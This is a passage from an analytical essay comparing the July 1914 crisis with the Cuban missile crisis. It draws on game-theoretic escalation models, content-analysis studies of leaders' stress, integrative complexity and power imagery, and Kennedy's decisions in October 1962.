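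The evidence of Vienna's beliefs is more indirect, because it is an outsider's impression. In mid-July the Italian ambassador in St Petersburg reported that Austria-Hungary expected Russia to protest but not to use force.

On 24 July, Russia's ministers decided in principle to mobilize part of the army if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, and to take other military measures if circumstances required. Zagare takes this as evidence that Russia was Hard at both levels. It is better evidence than the later mobilization would be, because the ministers made the decision before Austria-Hungary declared war. But deciding to take other military measures if necessary is not quite the same as deciding to fight Germany.

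After Russia announced the partial mobilization on 28 July, Bethmann Hollweg began to urge restraint on Vienna. That night he sent the Kaiser's proposal for a halt in Belgrade to Heinrich von Tschirschky, his ambassador in Vienna, and warned that Austria-Hungary might "incur the odium of having been responsible for a world war". In the same telegram he told Tschirschky to avoid giving the impression that Germany wanted to hold its ally back. He was much more direct in two telegrams sent five minutes apart at about three in the morning on 30 July, in which he pressed Vienna to talk to Russia and called a refusal a "serious error" and a "direct provocation".

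On Zagare's account, the partial mobilization had convinced the German leaders that Russia would fight. He follows Trachtenberg, who thinks the chancellor changed his mind before Grey's warning arrived. If Levy is right that the warning caused the change, the German leaders mostly changed their belief about Britain, which is not a player in the game. Zagare replies that Britain's position hardly mattered unless Russia was ready to press the issue. He also cites the historian Sidney Fay, who dates the turn in German policy to the afternoon of 27 July. That was before news of either the mobilization or the warning, so it would count against both explanations.

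Berchtold was much less impressed by the Russian move. When Tschirschky asked him to be satisfied with occupying some Serbian territory, he said he would have to consult the emperor. He accepted Grey's offer of mediation "in principle", provided operations in Serbia continued and Russia stopped mobilizing. The historian William Jannen concludes that Berchtold still thought he could keep Russia talking while Conrad crushed Serbia.

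The most striking evidence about Vienna is a telegram Conrad sent to Moltke on the night of 31 July, more than a day after the tsar had ordered general mobilization. Conrad wrote that his government was "not sure yet whether Russia is merely threatening" and would therefore not let itself be diverted from attacking Serbia. This supports Zagare's view that Vienna discounted the danger to the very end. But Conrad wrote only that Vienna was unsure, not that he expected Russia to back down, and we might expect an unsure government to wait.

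### Khrushchev and the blockade

Khrushchev expected the United States to accept the missiles as an accomplished fact. Zagare suggests he may have thought that the Americans would find them too late to act, or that Kennedy would not want to respond forcefully. In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) trace Khrushchev's low opinion of Kennedy to the Bay of Pigs and to the two leaders' 1961 meeting in Vienna. They write that he expected the missiles to be in place by mid-November, and that he planned then to sign a treaty with Castro, travel to New York to address the United Nations and issue an ultimatum over Berlin. This plan suggests he thought a confrontation over Cuba was unlikely.

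By 25 October Khrushchev had changed his mind. He told the Presidium, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, that the missiles might have to go, because "if we fire, they will also fire." He denied that this would be a capitulation and proposed asking for a guarantee that the United States would not attack Cuba. The Presidium agreed unanimously and left the timing to him. The next day he received a stream of reports that an American attack might come on the 27th, and sent Kennedy the long private letter offering terms.

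This is direct evidence of what Khrushchev expected, and no evidence as good exists for Berchtold. Khrushchev's behaviour over the following day also fits an explanation based on beliefs, because he seems to have demanded more when war looked less likely. According to Plokhy, he did so when the invasion he had feared did not come, and Dixit and colleagues add that the navy's mild enforcement of the blockade encouraged him.

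It is less clear that the blockade was the first thing to change his mind. According to Dixit and colleagues, the Presidium decided on 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, not to let the crisis lead to war. If so, the Soviet leaders were looking for a way to avoid war before they knew how the United States would respond. The discovery of the missiles may have been enough to alarm them. They were not entirely cautious, though. The Presidium twice drafted orders allowing the Soviet commander in Cuba to use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion, but cancelled both before sending them.

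Zagare accepts that Khrushchev began to reassess his position before Kennedy's message reached the Kremlin. He quotes the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who found no single piece of information that changed Khrushchev's mind. The blockade probably strengthened Khrushchev's existing fear of war.

### How sure the Challenger has to be

After a limited response, the Challenger's decision depends on how likely it thinks the Defender is to escalate in return. Call that probability *q*, and suppose, with invented payoffs, that the Challenger values winning by escalation at 0.7, a limited conflict at 0.5 and all-out war at 0. Stopping is worth 0.5 and escalating has an expected value of 0.7(1 − *q*), so escalating is better only if *q* is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

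In the earlier example, the government that put the chance at 25 per cent would press on and the one that put it at 75 per cent would stop, even if their aims and fears were identical.

Now suppose all-out war is worth −10 and nothing else changes. Escalating is then worth 0.7(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, which is more than 0.5 only if *q* is below 0.2/10.7, or about 2 per cent.

| Challenger's estimate of *q* | Value of escalating if war is worth 0 | Value of escalating if war is worth −10 | Value of stopping |
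| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.63 | −0.37 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.35 | −4.65 | 0.5 |

A Challenger that saw a 10 per cent chance of the opponent escalating would press on if it thought of war as Europe's generals did in 1914, but not if it was thinking of a nuclear war. Khrushchev may have stopped because he thought American escalation was likely, or because even a small chance of it was too much, which is Nye's crystal-ball effect. The first explanation concerns beliefs about the opponent and the second concerns the weapons both sides had. Both lead to the same choice, so we cannot tell from the game alone which mattered more in 1962.

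Khrushchev's remark on 25 October suggests he thought the Americans would fight back. But it doesn't show that he would have pressed on if he had thought the risk was only one in ten, and it is hard to believe that he would have.

The model's result for 1914 also depends on the payoffs. If Levy is right that Vienna preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace, all-out war should have a value above 0.5, say 0.6. Escalating would then be worth at least 0.6 to Vienna whatever Russia did. Vienna would therefore escalate even if it was certain that Russia would fight, so its beliefs about Russia would not have mattered at this stage.

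Zagare's explanation therefore requires Austria-Hungary to have preferred a settlement to a continental war, but its behaviour is consistent with either preference. His assumption is simpler because it does not require anyone in Vienna to have wanted a large war, but Levy has evidence that Austro-Hungarian leaders thought a negotiated peace would leave the Serbian threat in place. The two explanations may be closer than they seem, because leaders who saw little value in a settlement would need only modest confidence that Russia would back down. If they valued the settlement at 0.2, for example, the threshold would rise from 29 to 71 per cent, and Conrad's telegram makes much more sense at the higher figure.

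### Does the model explain the outcomes?

Zagare concludes that one model, the Asymmetric Escalation Game, fully explains how all three crises ended. He also thinks it reconciles two older models that scholars often treat as rivals. In the deterrence model, war comes when a state's threats are not credible enough to stop an aggressor, while in the spiral model, threats frighten the other side into making threats of its own. Both can happen under the game's rules, depending on what the players believe.

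That is an advance on earlier attempts. In *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing combined simple games with other theories of bargaining and tested their ideas on sixteen case studies, according to *The Deterrence Project*. Their game for the Bosnian crisis gives each side two choices and has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. One is Russia's retreat, but Snyder and Diesing did not explain why the players reached it rather than the other, which was just as rational.

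Snyder and Diesing's account of July 1914 has a different weakness. Zagare notes that the preferences they give Germany match Fritz Fischer's view, in which German leaders wanted a continental war. Those preferences make war easy to explain without any misjudgment. Snyder and Diesing were more perceptive about how leaders change their minds. They found that governments revise a strategy only when "a massive input of new information breaks through the barrier of the image". A partial mobilization broke through that barrier in Berlin but not in Vienna.

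They also treated the missile crisis as an American victory, as Zagare notes in *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2014). He calls it a compromise, because both leaders made concessions. The disagreement matters less in his own game, where a limited American response followed by Soviet restraint counts as a limited conflict whichever side gained more.

Zagare still has to choose among three equilibria of his model. In all three the Defender will most likely concede, so Russia's retreat in 1909 would fit any of them. He chooses the No-Response Equilibrium because it is the simplest and leaves no chance of Russian resistance. For July 1914, he says that both limited-response equilibria remain plausible until 30 July. Someone using the model on 28 July therefore could not have predicted whether the crisis would end in a settlement or a war.

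A further difficulty is that in the Escalatory Limited-Response Equilibrium, a Hard Challenger escalates only some of the time. This is because a Defender that is tactically Hard but strategically Soft sometimes responds in kind as a bluff. If the Challenger always called the bluff, such a Defender would be better off conceding, and if the Challenger never called it, the Defender would always bluff. Even an observer who knew everyone's preferences and beliefs could therefore not have known that Austria-Hungary would press on. Zagare wants an explanation to show that events could not have gone otherwise, and this one does not. It does fit the weak structural claim quite well, because it gives war a probability.

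Zagare's assignment of types is also open to question. He knows how each crisis ended, and for 1962 he reasons partly backwards from the ending, arguing that the settlement would be "simply inexplicable" unless Khrushchev had revised his beliefs. But in two of the three equilibria matched to 1909, 1914 and 1962, a Soft Challenger never escalates after a limited response. In the third, the No-Response Equilibrium, it might, but a limited response never comes. If Khrushchev preferred losing a confrontation over Cuba to fighting a nuclear war, he was Soft and would have stopped in either of the first two equilibria. That preference is plausible, since his colleagues had decided on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war.

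The order of moves fits 1914 imperfectly too. In the game, Austria-Hungary escalates and Russia then replies, but Russia was the first great power to mobilize fully, on 30 July, and Austria-Hungary followed the next day. The tsar told the Kaiser that he had acted because Austria-Hungary had already mobilized against Russia, which was not true. Zagare counts Berchtold's refusal to compromise and the continued advance on Serbia as Austria-Hungary's escalation. This is defensible, but it means that a false report may partly explain what the model attributes to a deliberate choice.

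The model also cannot give a single Challenger two opposite beliefs. Zagare treats Germany and Austria-Hungary as one player until the partial mobilization and then has to separate them. He argues that Germany had lost control of its ally by then, so only Vienna's beliefs mattered. But if Levy is right that Germany could still have stopped Berchtold by threatening to withdraw its support, Vienna's misjudgement led to war partly because Bethmann Hollweg never made that threat.

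The model's biggest gap is that it takes the players' initial beliefs as given, so it does not explain why Vienna and Berlin read the same mobilization so differently. The historian Samuel Williamson suggests that the Austrians may have been too confident that Germany's promise would frighten Russia, or may have expected the tsar to sympathize with a fellow monarchy after a royal murder. He also thinks they were so set on fighting Serbia that they ignored any information that might have changed their plans.

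Some of these beliefs had structural causes. Russia had backed down in 1909 when it was weak, and German leaders expected it to do so again. Other beliefs look more like the failings of particular people. The strong structural claim requires that anyone in Berchtold's position would have misread the partial mobilization, but Bethmann Hollweg, whose country shared most of Austria-Hungary's situation, apparently did not misread it. In *The Games of July*, Zagare calls the war unintended but neither accidental nor inevitable. The evidence on beliefs supports him on all three points, though Levy's ranking of preferences leaves more doubt about how far Vienna's leaders intended the war.

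### When waiting is dangerous

In Zagare's game, all-out war begins only when both sides choose to escalate. The incidents involving the U-2s and the submarine B-59 suggest that war could also have begun while Kennedy and Khrushchev were both trying to avoid it. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath include this risk in their model of the missile crisis.

The model is based on the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both suffer a disaster. In this version the game lasts thirteen days, and each side decides every day whether to concede. If both refuse, a disaster happens that day with a probability that neither can control. The probability starts at 1 per cent and rises steadily, with sharp increases on 26 and 27 October. It reaches 100 per cent on the 28th, on the assumption that American plans for an attack would otherwise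 have gone ahead then.

Each side knows how bad a disaster would be for itself but not for its opponent. Dixit and colleagues give winning a value of 1, losing a value of −1 and disaster a value of −*C*, where *C* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 10. The 10 per cent of possible governments with a *C* below 1 would rather have the disaster than lose, so they never concede.

Let *q* now be the chance that the other side concedes on the last day. A government that concedes expects to lose (1 − *q*), because it loses 1 only if the other side stands firm. A government that holds out expects a payoff of *q* − (1 − *q*)*C*. Conceding is better if *C* is greater than 1 + *q*/(1 − *q*). If the other side is 50 per cent likely to concede, only governments with a *C* above 2 concede. If the other side is 80 per cent likely to concede, a government will hold out even when a disaster would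 be almost five times as bad for it as losing.

On earlier days each side must also consider what will happen if the crisis continues. The governments that fear disaster most tend to drop out early, so those that remain are increasingly stubborn. By the last two days only those with a *C* below 1.8 are left. In the model, the chance of disaster on Saturday 27 October is nearly 50 per cent, and the cumulative risk over the whole unresolved crisis is nearly 60 per cent.

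These figures depend on inputs that Dixit and colleagues describe as guesses. They based the daily risks partly on Kennedy's estimate, on the day the blockade began, that the chance of war was 20 per cent, so the results do not independently confirm that estimate. The more reliable lesson is that a crisis can become more dangerous even while each side is learning about the other, because the governments still holding out are the least willing to give in.

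The model probably exaggerates how stubborn Khrushchev was. When the Presidium approved his terms on 25 October, it also agreed to "look around" for a better deal. The players in this game can only concede or hold out, so the model cannot represent a leader who has decided to settle but is still bargaining over the terms. Zagare raised a similar objection in 2014 to earlier models of brinkmanship, the deliberate use of a shared risk to make an opponent give way. Those models ended in victory or disaster, but the missile crisis ended in a bargain.

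Dixit and colleagues are more convincing about the danger of delay. The Americans did not know about the Presidium's decision and planned an air strike for the Monday or Tuesday. On the Saturday, the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, told the ExComm, "We haven't got but one more day." Both governments wanted a settlement, but they could have run out of time before either learned what the other would accept.

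Daniel Ellsberg, then a young adviser in one of the working groups, put the chance of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. He reasoned that the United States had so many more nuclear weapons that Khrushchev would have to back down. He later decided that his seniors' much higher estimates had been correct. He had been thinking about what Khrushchev would choose to do, but had not known how far the leaders on both sides were losing control of events.

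## Thinking under stress: studies that measured the documents of both crises

Fear, fatigue and lack of time may have changed how some leaders thought, which could help explain why Vienna and Berlin read Russia's partial mobilization so differently. *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George, 1986) reviews the psychological research on stress. Moderate stress tends to improve performance, but severe or prolonged stress impairs it. People then notice less, cling to their ideas and think less far ahead. The point at which stress becomes harmful varies with the person and the task. George also warns that most of the laboratory subjects were students, not political leaders.

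The leaders of 1914 and 1962 left thousands of documents. Since the 1960s, researchers have scored them using content analysis, counting or rating features of each text by fixed rules.

### Time, choices and messages in 1914

In *The 1914 Case* (1965), the political scientist Ole Holsti used published documents from the Austro-Hungarian, British, French, German and Russian archives. He predicted that as stress rose, leaders would treat time as more important and think more about the immediate future. He also compared how they described their own options with how they described those of allies and enemies, and studied the flow of messages. Agreement between his coders was 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

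Holsti divided the documents into twelve periods of roughly equal volume and tested whether time mattered more to leaders from 29 July onwards than before. His quotations illustrate such a change. Conrad was thinking in years when he said that war would have been "a game with open cards" in 1908–09 but was now a gamble. In late July the Kaiser was counting hours when he refused to leave his fleet in Norway because Russian torpedo boats could close the straits out of the Baltic within sixteen hours.

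The Russian Baltic fleet was no match for the German navy. It was part of Russia's planned mobilization only because the tsar had added "and Baltic" by hand to a resolution about the Black Sea fleet, and none of his ministers pointed out that this would look hostile to Germany. Holsti notes that no state in 1914 could cripple another with one rapid blow, yet in the last week of the crisis leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could and would do so.

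Leaders also tended to say that they had no choice but their opponents did. "Then I must mobilize too!" Wilhelm wrote when he learned of Russia's preparations, and he told the tsar that it was still in the tsar's power to avert disaster. Grey thought mediation could begin as soon as Germany would "press the button". Wilhelm thought Britain could calm the crisis at once by telling Russia and France that it would not help them.

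Such statements show that the people in charge thought they had no choice, but this may be weaker evidence for the strong structural claim than it seems. If Wilhelm and Grey were right about each other, both governments had more choice than they admitted.

They also had a motive for denying it, since doing so put the blame on somebody else. Holsti considered this and found that the most private documents, such as the Kaiser's notes in the margins of telegrams, did not differ materially from the rest. The leaders therefore probably believed much of what they wrote, although they may also have been making excuses to themselves.

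The dates of the twelve periods show how fast the flow of messages grew. One period covers the fortnight from 3 to 16 July and another covers only 26 July, so leaders produced about as many relevant documents on that day as in the whole fortnight. Holsti suspected that leaders had more to read than they could absorb, but he had no good measure of their limit.

Holsti's *Crisis, escalation, war* (1972) also examined time pressure, policy options and communication in October 1962. That crisis differed from 1914 in all three. Kennedy had six days to deliberate before announcing anything, his advisers wrote out two rival plans in full, and he and Khrushchev wrote to each other directly. Some of these differences came from the situation rather than from clearer thinking. The Soviet government did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, so nobody was pressing Kennedy for an answer that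 week.

### Hostility before the mobilizations

Holsti and his colleagues Richard Brody and Robert North also wanted to compare 1914 and 1962 in numbers, and they described a way to do it in a 1964 paper, published in Spanish as *Violencia y hostilidad*. They split each exchange between states into four steps: what one state does, how the other side's leaders perceive it, what those leaders say they intend, and what they then do. A researcher who counted only troop movements would miss the two middle steps. In 1914, for example, Russia's partial mobilization was meant to deter Austria-Hungary. German leaders perceived it as a serious threat to Germany and said they would mobilize too, which they did three days later.

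Holsti and colleagues found more than 5,000 perceptions in the documents of 1914, of which 986 concerned hostility between the two alliances. They rated each for intensity from 1 to 9, and separately rated the violence of the two sides' actions. The table shows seven of their twelve periods. The Dual Alliance is Germany and Austria-Hungary, and the Triple Entente is Britain, France and Russia.

| Period | Hostility, Dual Alliance | Hostility, Triple Entente | Violence, Dual Alliance | Violence, Triple Entente |
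| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June–2 July | 3.46 | 3.67 | 4.25 | 4.38 |
| 21–25 July | 4.13 | 4.25 | 5.38 | 4.28 |
| 28 July | 4.83 | 5.61 | 6.06 | 4.68 |
| 30 July | 5.50 | 5.44 | 5.10 | 4.60 |
| 31 July | 5.80 | 5.58 | 6.30 | 5.50 |
| 1–2 August | 6.89 | 5.70 | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| 3–4 August | 6.42 | 6.10 | 6.08 | 6.03 |

Over all twelve periods and both alliances, hostility and violence had a correlation of 0.64, so differences in hostility statistically account for about 41 per cent of the differences in violence. This is weak evidence that one caused the other, because both rose during the crisis and any two things that rise together will correlate. An earlier study by the same group provides better evidence that words mattered. It found that hostility rose steadily before any of the mobilizations, so leaders were already reacting to threats and diplomatic moves by then.

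The level of hostility in the documents was a poor predictor of who would attack. Until 29 July it was higher in the Entente's, although Vienna and Berlin had started the crisis.

The 1914 documents also offered little evidence of when an exchange of threats dies down, because that exchange led to war. The group therefore applied the same framework to the missile crisis. *Measuring Affect and Action in Inter National Reaction Models* (1964) traces how hostile each superpower's statements were as the crisis developed.

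### The complexity of the messages

The psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock measured how leaders reasoned rather than how hostile they were. They scored texts for integrative complexity, which is how far a text distinguishes several sides of a question and connects them. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) describes the scale, which runs from 1 to 7. A text scores 1 if it recognizes only one point of view, 3 if it recognizes at least two without connecting them, and 5 if it connects them, for instance by weighing one against the other. A 7 requires a general principle that explains how the connections work. The invented statements below show the lower levels.

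| Score | Invented statement |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Serbia is our enemy and we must crush it. |
| 3 | Serbia is a threat to us. On the other hand, an attack might bring in Russia. |
| 5 | The harder we punish Serbia, the more likely Russia is to fight, so we need a penalty that protects us and that Russia can accept. |

Researchers normally pick at least five paragraphs at random for each person and period and average the paragraphs' scores. Coders qualify once their scores correlate with an expert's at 0.85 or higher.

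Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored diplomatic messages from five crises. The crises of 1914 and of Korea in 1950 led to war, while the Agadir crisis of 1911, the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and the missile crisis ended peacefully. Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

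Complexity did not fall during the Agadir crisis, even though that crisis involved many of the same governments and some of the same leaders as July 1914, and nobody had nuclear weapons. *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez, 1977), a related study of speeches at the United Nations, found that complexity dropped, as it had in 1914, in the months before the Middle East wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973.

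People who think in complex ways can still judge badly. Suedfeld and colleagues point out that the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain reasoned in a fairly complex way at the Munich conference of 1938, but Hitler outmanoeuvred him with much simpler ideas. A complex thinker may also take too long over a decision or be distracted by trivial details.

### Hawks, doves and the Kennedy brothers

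For the missile crisis, researchers could score what American officials said to one another in private as well as finished diplomatic messages. *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld, 1995) found that members of the Kennedy administration maintained moderate complexity through even the most dangerous moments. The "hawks", who leaned towards an attack, did not differ significantly in complexity from the "doves", so an adviser could evidently see many sides of the problem and still want to bomb Cuba.

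Complexity scores rose as officials grasped how serious the problem was and weighed solutions, then fell as options closed and no settlement appeared. This does not quite match the rise that Suedfeld and Tetlock found for 1962, probably because they scored diplomatic messages. If American officials began to think in simpler terms and the crisis still ended peacefully, a drop in complexity is not enough to cause a war.

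John and Robert Kennedy did not show this drop. Suedfeld and colleagues suggest this was because only the brothers knew of the secret agreement to remove the American missiles from Turkey. But a few other advisers also knew of it, and Robert Kennedy did not make the offer until the night of 27 October, so the agreement cannot explain the brothers' scores on earlier days. They may have coped better with strain than their colleagues. Other leaders have shown the same steadiness, including Gromyko, whose complexity stayed relatively high in crises where his colleagues' fell. Such differences favour a leadership explanation, because people in much the same situation reacted differently.

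### Power and affiliation

The psychologist David Winter counted themes in documents rather than scoring their level of reasoning. *Power imagery* means statements about influencing, controlling or impressing others, including by force. *Affiliation imagery* means statements about friendly relations. Coders counted both per thousand words, and Winter converted the counts to standard scores and subtracted affiliation from power.

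In messages between the British and German governments in 1914, this difference rose from −8.33 early in the crisis to 3.33 late in it. In messages between the American and Soviet governments in 1962, it fell from 10.67 to −10.50. However, the 1914 figures leave out Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, whose quarrel started the war. The late messages of 1962 also include the ones in which Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on terms, and messages that settle a crisis are bound to sound friendlier than ultimatums.

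*Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) found that British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents in 1914 increasingly exaggerated the power imagery when reporting the other side's statements and played it down when reporting their own side's. American and Soviet newspapers showed no such pattern in the missile crisis. Winter used only newspapers for 1962, and Soviet papers printed what the government wanted, so they may be a poor guide to what Khrushchev's circle believed.

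Exaggeration could escalate a crisis even if neither side wanted that. In *A Motivational-Perceptual Model of the Conflict Escalation Process*, each country exaggerates the other's desire for power, feels more threatened and answers with more power imagery of its own. As an illustration, if each government tried to match the other's tone but heard it as 20 per cent more aggressive than it was, the tone after six messages would be about three times as aggressive as at the start, whereas it would stay the same if both heard correctly.

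Some experimental evidence supports this. In a laboratory study that Langner and Winter report in *The Motivational Basis of Concessions and Compromise*, participants answered a diplomatic letter. The letter's motive imagery and concessions affected their replies, and the imagery in their replies was related to the policies they chose. The order of cause and effect is clear here, at least for participants who were not leading a country through a crisis.

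### Nine pairs of crises

Two crises are too few to test any of this, so Winter matched nine crises that led to war with nine similar ones that did not. For each pair, the table shows the difference between the two crises' scores for power imagery minus affiliation imagery. A positive number means the war crisis scored higher, as he predicted.

| War crisis and peaceful crisis | Difference | Significance |
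| --- | --- | --- |
| Mexican War and Oregon boundary dispute | 0.917 | *p* = .025 |
| American Civil War and Compromise of 1850 | 0.054 | not significant |
| First World War and crises of 1909–12 | 0.967 | *p* = .018 |
| Poland 1939 and Munich 1938 | 0.455 | *p* = .016 |
| United States and Japan, 1941 and 1939 | −1.164 | *p* = .067 |
| United States in Vietnam and in Indochina earlier | 0.483 | *p* = .11 |
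| Soviet Union in Hungary and in Poland | 2.207 | *p* < .001 |
| Bay of Pigs and missile crisis | 0.618 | not significant |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 1990 and 1961 | 0.045 | not significant |

The *p* value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the outcome of a crisis were unrelated to the score. For all nine pairs together it is below .001, which is strong evidence of a link. Eight of the nine differences are in the predicted direction. If there were no link, eight or more would be in that direction only about 2 per cent of the time.

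The link is uneven, though. The Soviet pair accounts for nearly half of the total difference, and only four of the nine pairs differ significantly (*p* < .05). In the same eighteen crises, integrative complexity had a weaker link to the outcome than power imagery did. It was higher in the peaceful crises, but with a *p* of .075, which only weakly supports Suedfeld and Tetlock's result.

Comparing the Bay of Pigs with the missile crisis is a weak test either way. The difference of 0.618 is larger than the significant difference between Munich and Poland, but Langner and Winter's study, which drew on Winter's collection, had only seven documents for the Bay of Pigs and twelve for the missile crisis. The Bay of Pigs was also an odd match because it was a fight between Cuban exiles and Castro's army, not between the superpowers.

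In *Prophesying War* (Inference, 2019), Jason Quinn and Laurel Stone review a book by Winter that uses eight such pairs, and they criticize the whole approach. They object that he chose the crises by their outcomes and that most pairs came from a single continuing conflict. The Munich crisis, for example, counts as peaceful although war followed within a year. They also argue that a short summary of a speech will contain more power imagery per thousand words than the speech itself, because it keeps the main points and drops the rest. In one of Winter's examples, a newspaper report of a speech by Abraham Lincoln contained one power image in 243 words, or about 4 per thousand. A hostile paper's shorter report contained two, or nearly 17 per thousand.

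Winter replied in Inference that Mill's method of difference requires closely related cases, and that the Bay of Pigs came before the missile crisis, so peace in that pair did not merely postpone a war. This is a fair answer about those two cases, but it does not remove the problem of choosing cases by their outcomes.

The objection about summaries is serious for the 1914 newspapers, which may have reported foreign statements more briefly than their own government's. But American and Soviet newspapers must also have shortened foreign speeches in 1962, and they showed no such asymmetry. Shortening alone therefore cannot explain the contrast between the crises unless the 1914 papers did it much more unevenly.

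### Cause, symptom or persuasion

Langner and Winter say that differences between war and peace crises could be a cause or an effect of the outcome. The same is true of differences in integrative complexity. Stress may have narrowed leaders' thinking in 1914 and led them into war. But leaders who have already decided to fight no longer need to weigh alternatives, and that alone will make their messages simpler.

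Good evidence supports the second possibility. Suedfeld and colleagues report that before a surprise attack, complexity falls in the attacking government but not in the one it is about to attack. They also cite a study of Canadian prime ministers whose complexity fell when they settled on decisive solutions to domestic disputes, which carried no prospect of war. The sociologist Theodore Abel, whom Holsti quotes as an opponent of his hypotheses, argued in 1941 that governments decide on war calmly and long before it begins. His argument fits Vienna, where ministers agreed on 7 July to send an ultimatum they expected Serbia to refuse, much better than it fits London. Researchers could test the second possibility by scoring Austria-Hungary's documents separately to see whether their complexity fell before the frantic last week.

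Diplomats also write to persuade. A government may send a blunt message to look firm or a balanced one to look reasonable, whatever its leaders think. Guttieri and colleagues found that American leaders' private statements in 1962 were significantly more complex than their public ones, as we would expect if persuasion affected the scores. Three other studies of leaders found no such difference. A government planning a surprise attack also has every reason to sound open-minded, yet its messages become less complex. Persuasion therefore explains some of the scores but probably not the whole pattern.

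Another worry is that coders know how the crises ended. The usual precaution, described in *Conceptual/integrative complexity* by Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), is to remove identifying details as far as possible and give the paragraphs to coders who don't know their source. They accept that a coder's knowledge of the history may still affect the scores. A paragraph about missiles in Cuba, for example, would be hard to disguise. Later comparisons of informed and uninformed coders found no major differences, so this is probably a smaller problem than the order of cause and effect.

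### A test on 142 crises

A computer that scores every text by the same rules avoids the problem of coders who know the outcome, and it can cover far more crises. Bradford Morrison used one to score 1.3 million paragraphs by 95 American, British and Russian or Soviet heads of government. His presentation *The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (2023) covers the 142 crises between 1918 and 2019 for which he had enough text, so it does not include July 1914.

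Complexity tended to be low in the two months before a crisis began. During a crisis, leaders with lower complexity chose stronger responses, on a four-step scale from words or inaction to violence. Scores for individual crises ranged from 1.29 to 2.58, and the expected response at the lowest score was about one step stronger than at the highest. The link between complexity and response was no longer significant once Morrison controlled for whether a violent event had triggered the crisis and how grave the threat was.

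An obvious explanation is that having its soldiers attacked makes a government likely both to speak more simply and to shoot back, so neither has to cause the other. In Morrison's data, complexity was indeed slightly lower in crises that began with violence.

Morrison, in *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* (2024), tested two opposite predictions. Complex thinkers might avoid violence because they are better at finding a compromise, or simple thinkers might avoid it because opponents believe their threats. Lower complexity went with more reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths, which favours the first prediction. But Morrison found no significant link between complexity and which side started the violence, or between complexity and how successful a government was at the end. The link with starting violence would have been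 the most useful for July 1914.

In the 2023 presentation, complexity was higher when a country faced a threat that could end its existence or gravely damage it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if stress simply narrowed people's thinking. Leaders may think harder when a mistake could destroy their country. Nuclear war was a threat of that kind, so the rise in complexity in 1962 may have been an effect of nuclear weapons rather than a separate reason the crisis ended peacefully.

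## Leaders' choices, the lesson of 1914 and luck

President Kennedy's reasoning stayed complex while most of his advisers' reasoning grew simpler, and he made choices that many of them opposed. These differences are the strongest support for explaining the peace in 1962 by leadership. The advisers had the same intelligence reports as Kennedy, faced the same deadline and feared the same weapons. If they would have attacked where he did not, the situation alone cannot explain why there was no war.

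The best evidence comes from Kennedy's secret recordings of the ExComm. Sheldon Stern, who was the historian at the John F. Kennedy Library for 23 years, was the first scholar to evaluate them. He lists warlike proposals that Kennedy turned down, such as seizing a Soviet ship that had already reversed course and attacking a submarine to enforce the blockade, in an article for History News Network. He finds that Kennedy often stood almost alone against the ExComm, the Joint Chiefs and the leaders of Congress.

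### Rules for a good "what if"

The claim that Kennedy's choices mattered means that another president might have chosen differently, with different results. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, proposes eight rules for judging such claims.

| Rule | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Clarity | State the change, the supposed result and the principle that connects them |
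| Logical consistency | The change must not undermine the reasoning that leads to the result |
| Enabling changes | Anything else needed to make the change possible must not undermine it |
| Historical consistency | Alter as little of the past as possible |
| Theoretical consistency | Name the theories and findings the argument relies on |
| Compound probability | Remember that a chain of steps is less likely than any one of them |
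| Interconnection | Say what else the change would have altered |
| Later effects | Ask whether events would have returned to their old course anyway |

Lebow's example is the claim that Richard Nixon, who narrowly lost the 1960 election to Kennedy, would have bombed the missile sites. Nixon was more hawkish and would not have had McNamara to argue for restraint. But for the same reasons he would probably have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs landing. If that had overthrown Castro, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to.

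Imagining a later change of president avoids this problem. If Kennedy had died in September 1962, Vice President Lyndon Johnson would have inherited Castro, the missiles and the same advisers. Nobody knows what Johnson would have done, but he is a fairer comparison than Nixon.

### Four decisions in October 1962

Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, reported that the idea of an air strike appealed to almost everyone, including the president, on the first two days of the crisis. The political scientist Alexander George describes this in his chapter of *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, by George, Hall and Simons, and quotes Kennedy's later admission that if he had had to act in the first twenty-four hours, "I don't think we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did."

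Kennedy refused to hurry. He held back his own opinion and asked for alternatives. A president with less patience could easily have ordered a strike that week. But Kennedy also had time to wait because the U-2 had found the missiles early. His administration had decided on 10 September to avoid flights over western Cuba, and it set that decision aside in time for the flight of 14 October. Intelligence specialists then thought the missiles were about ten days from being ready. If the flight had come ten days later, Kennedy might have had to act on his first impulse.

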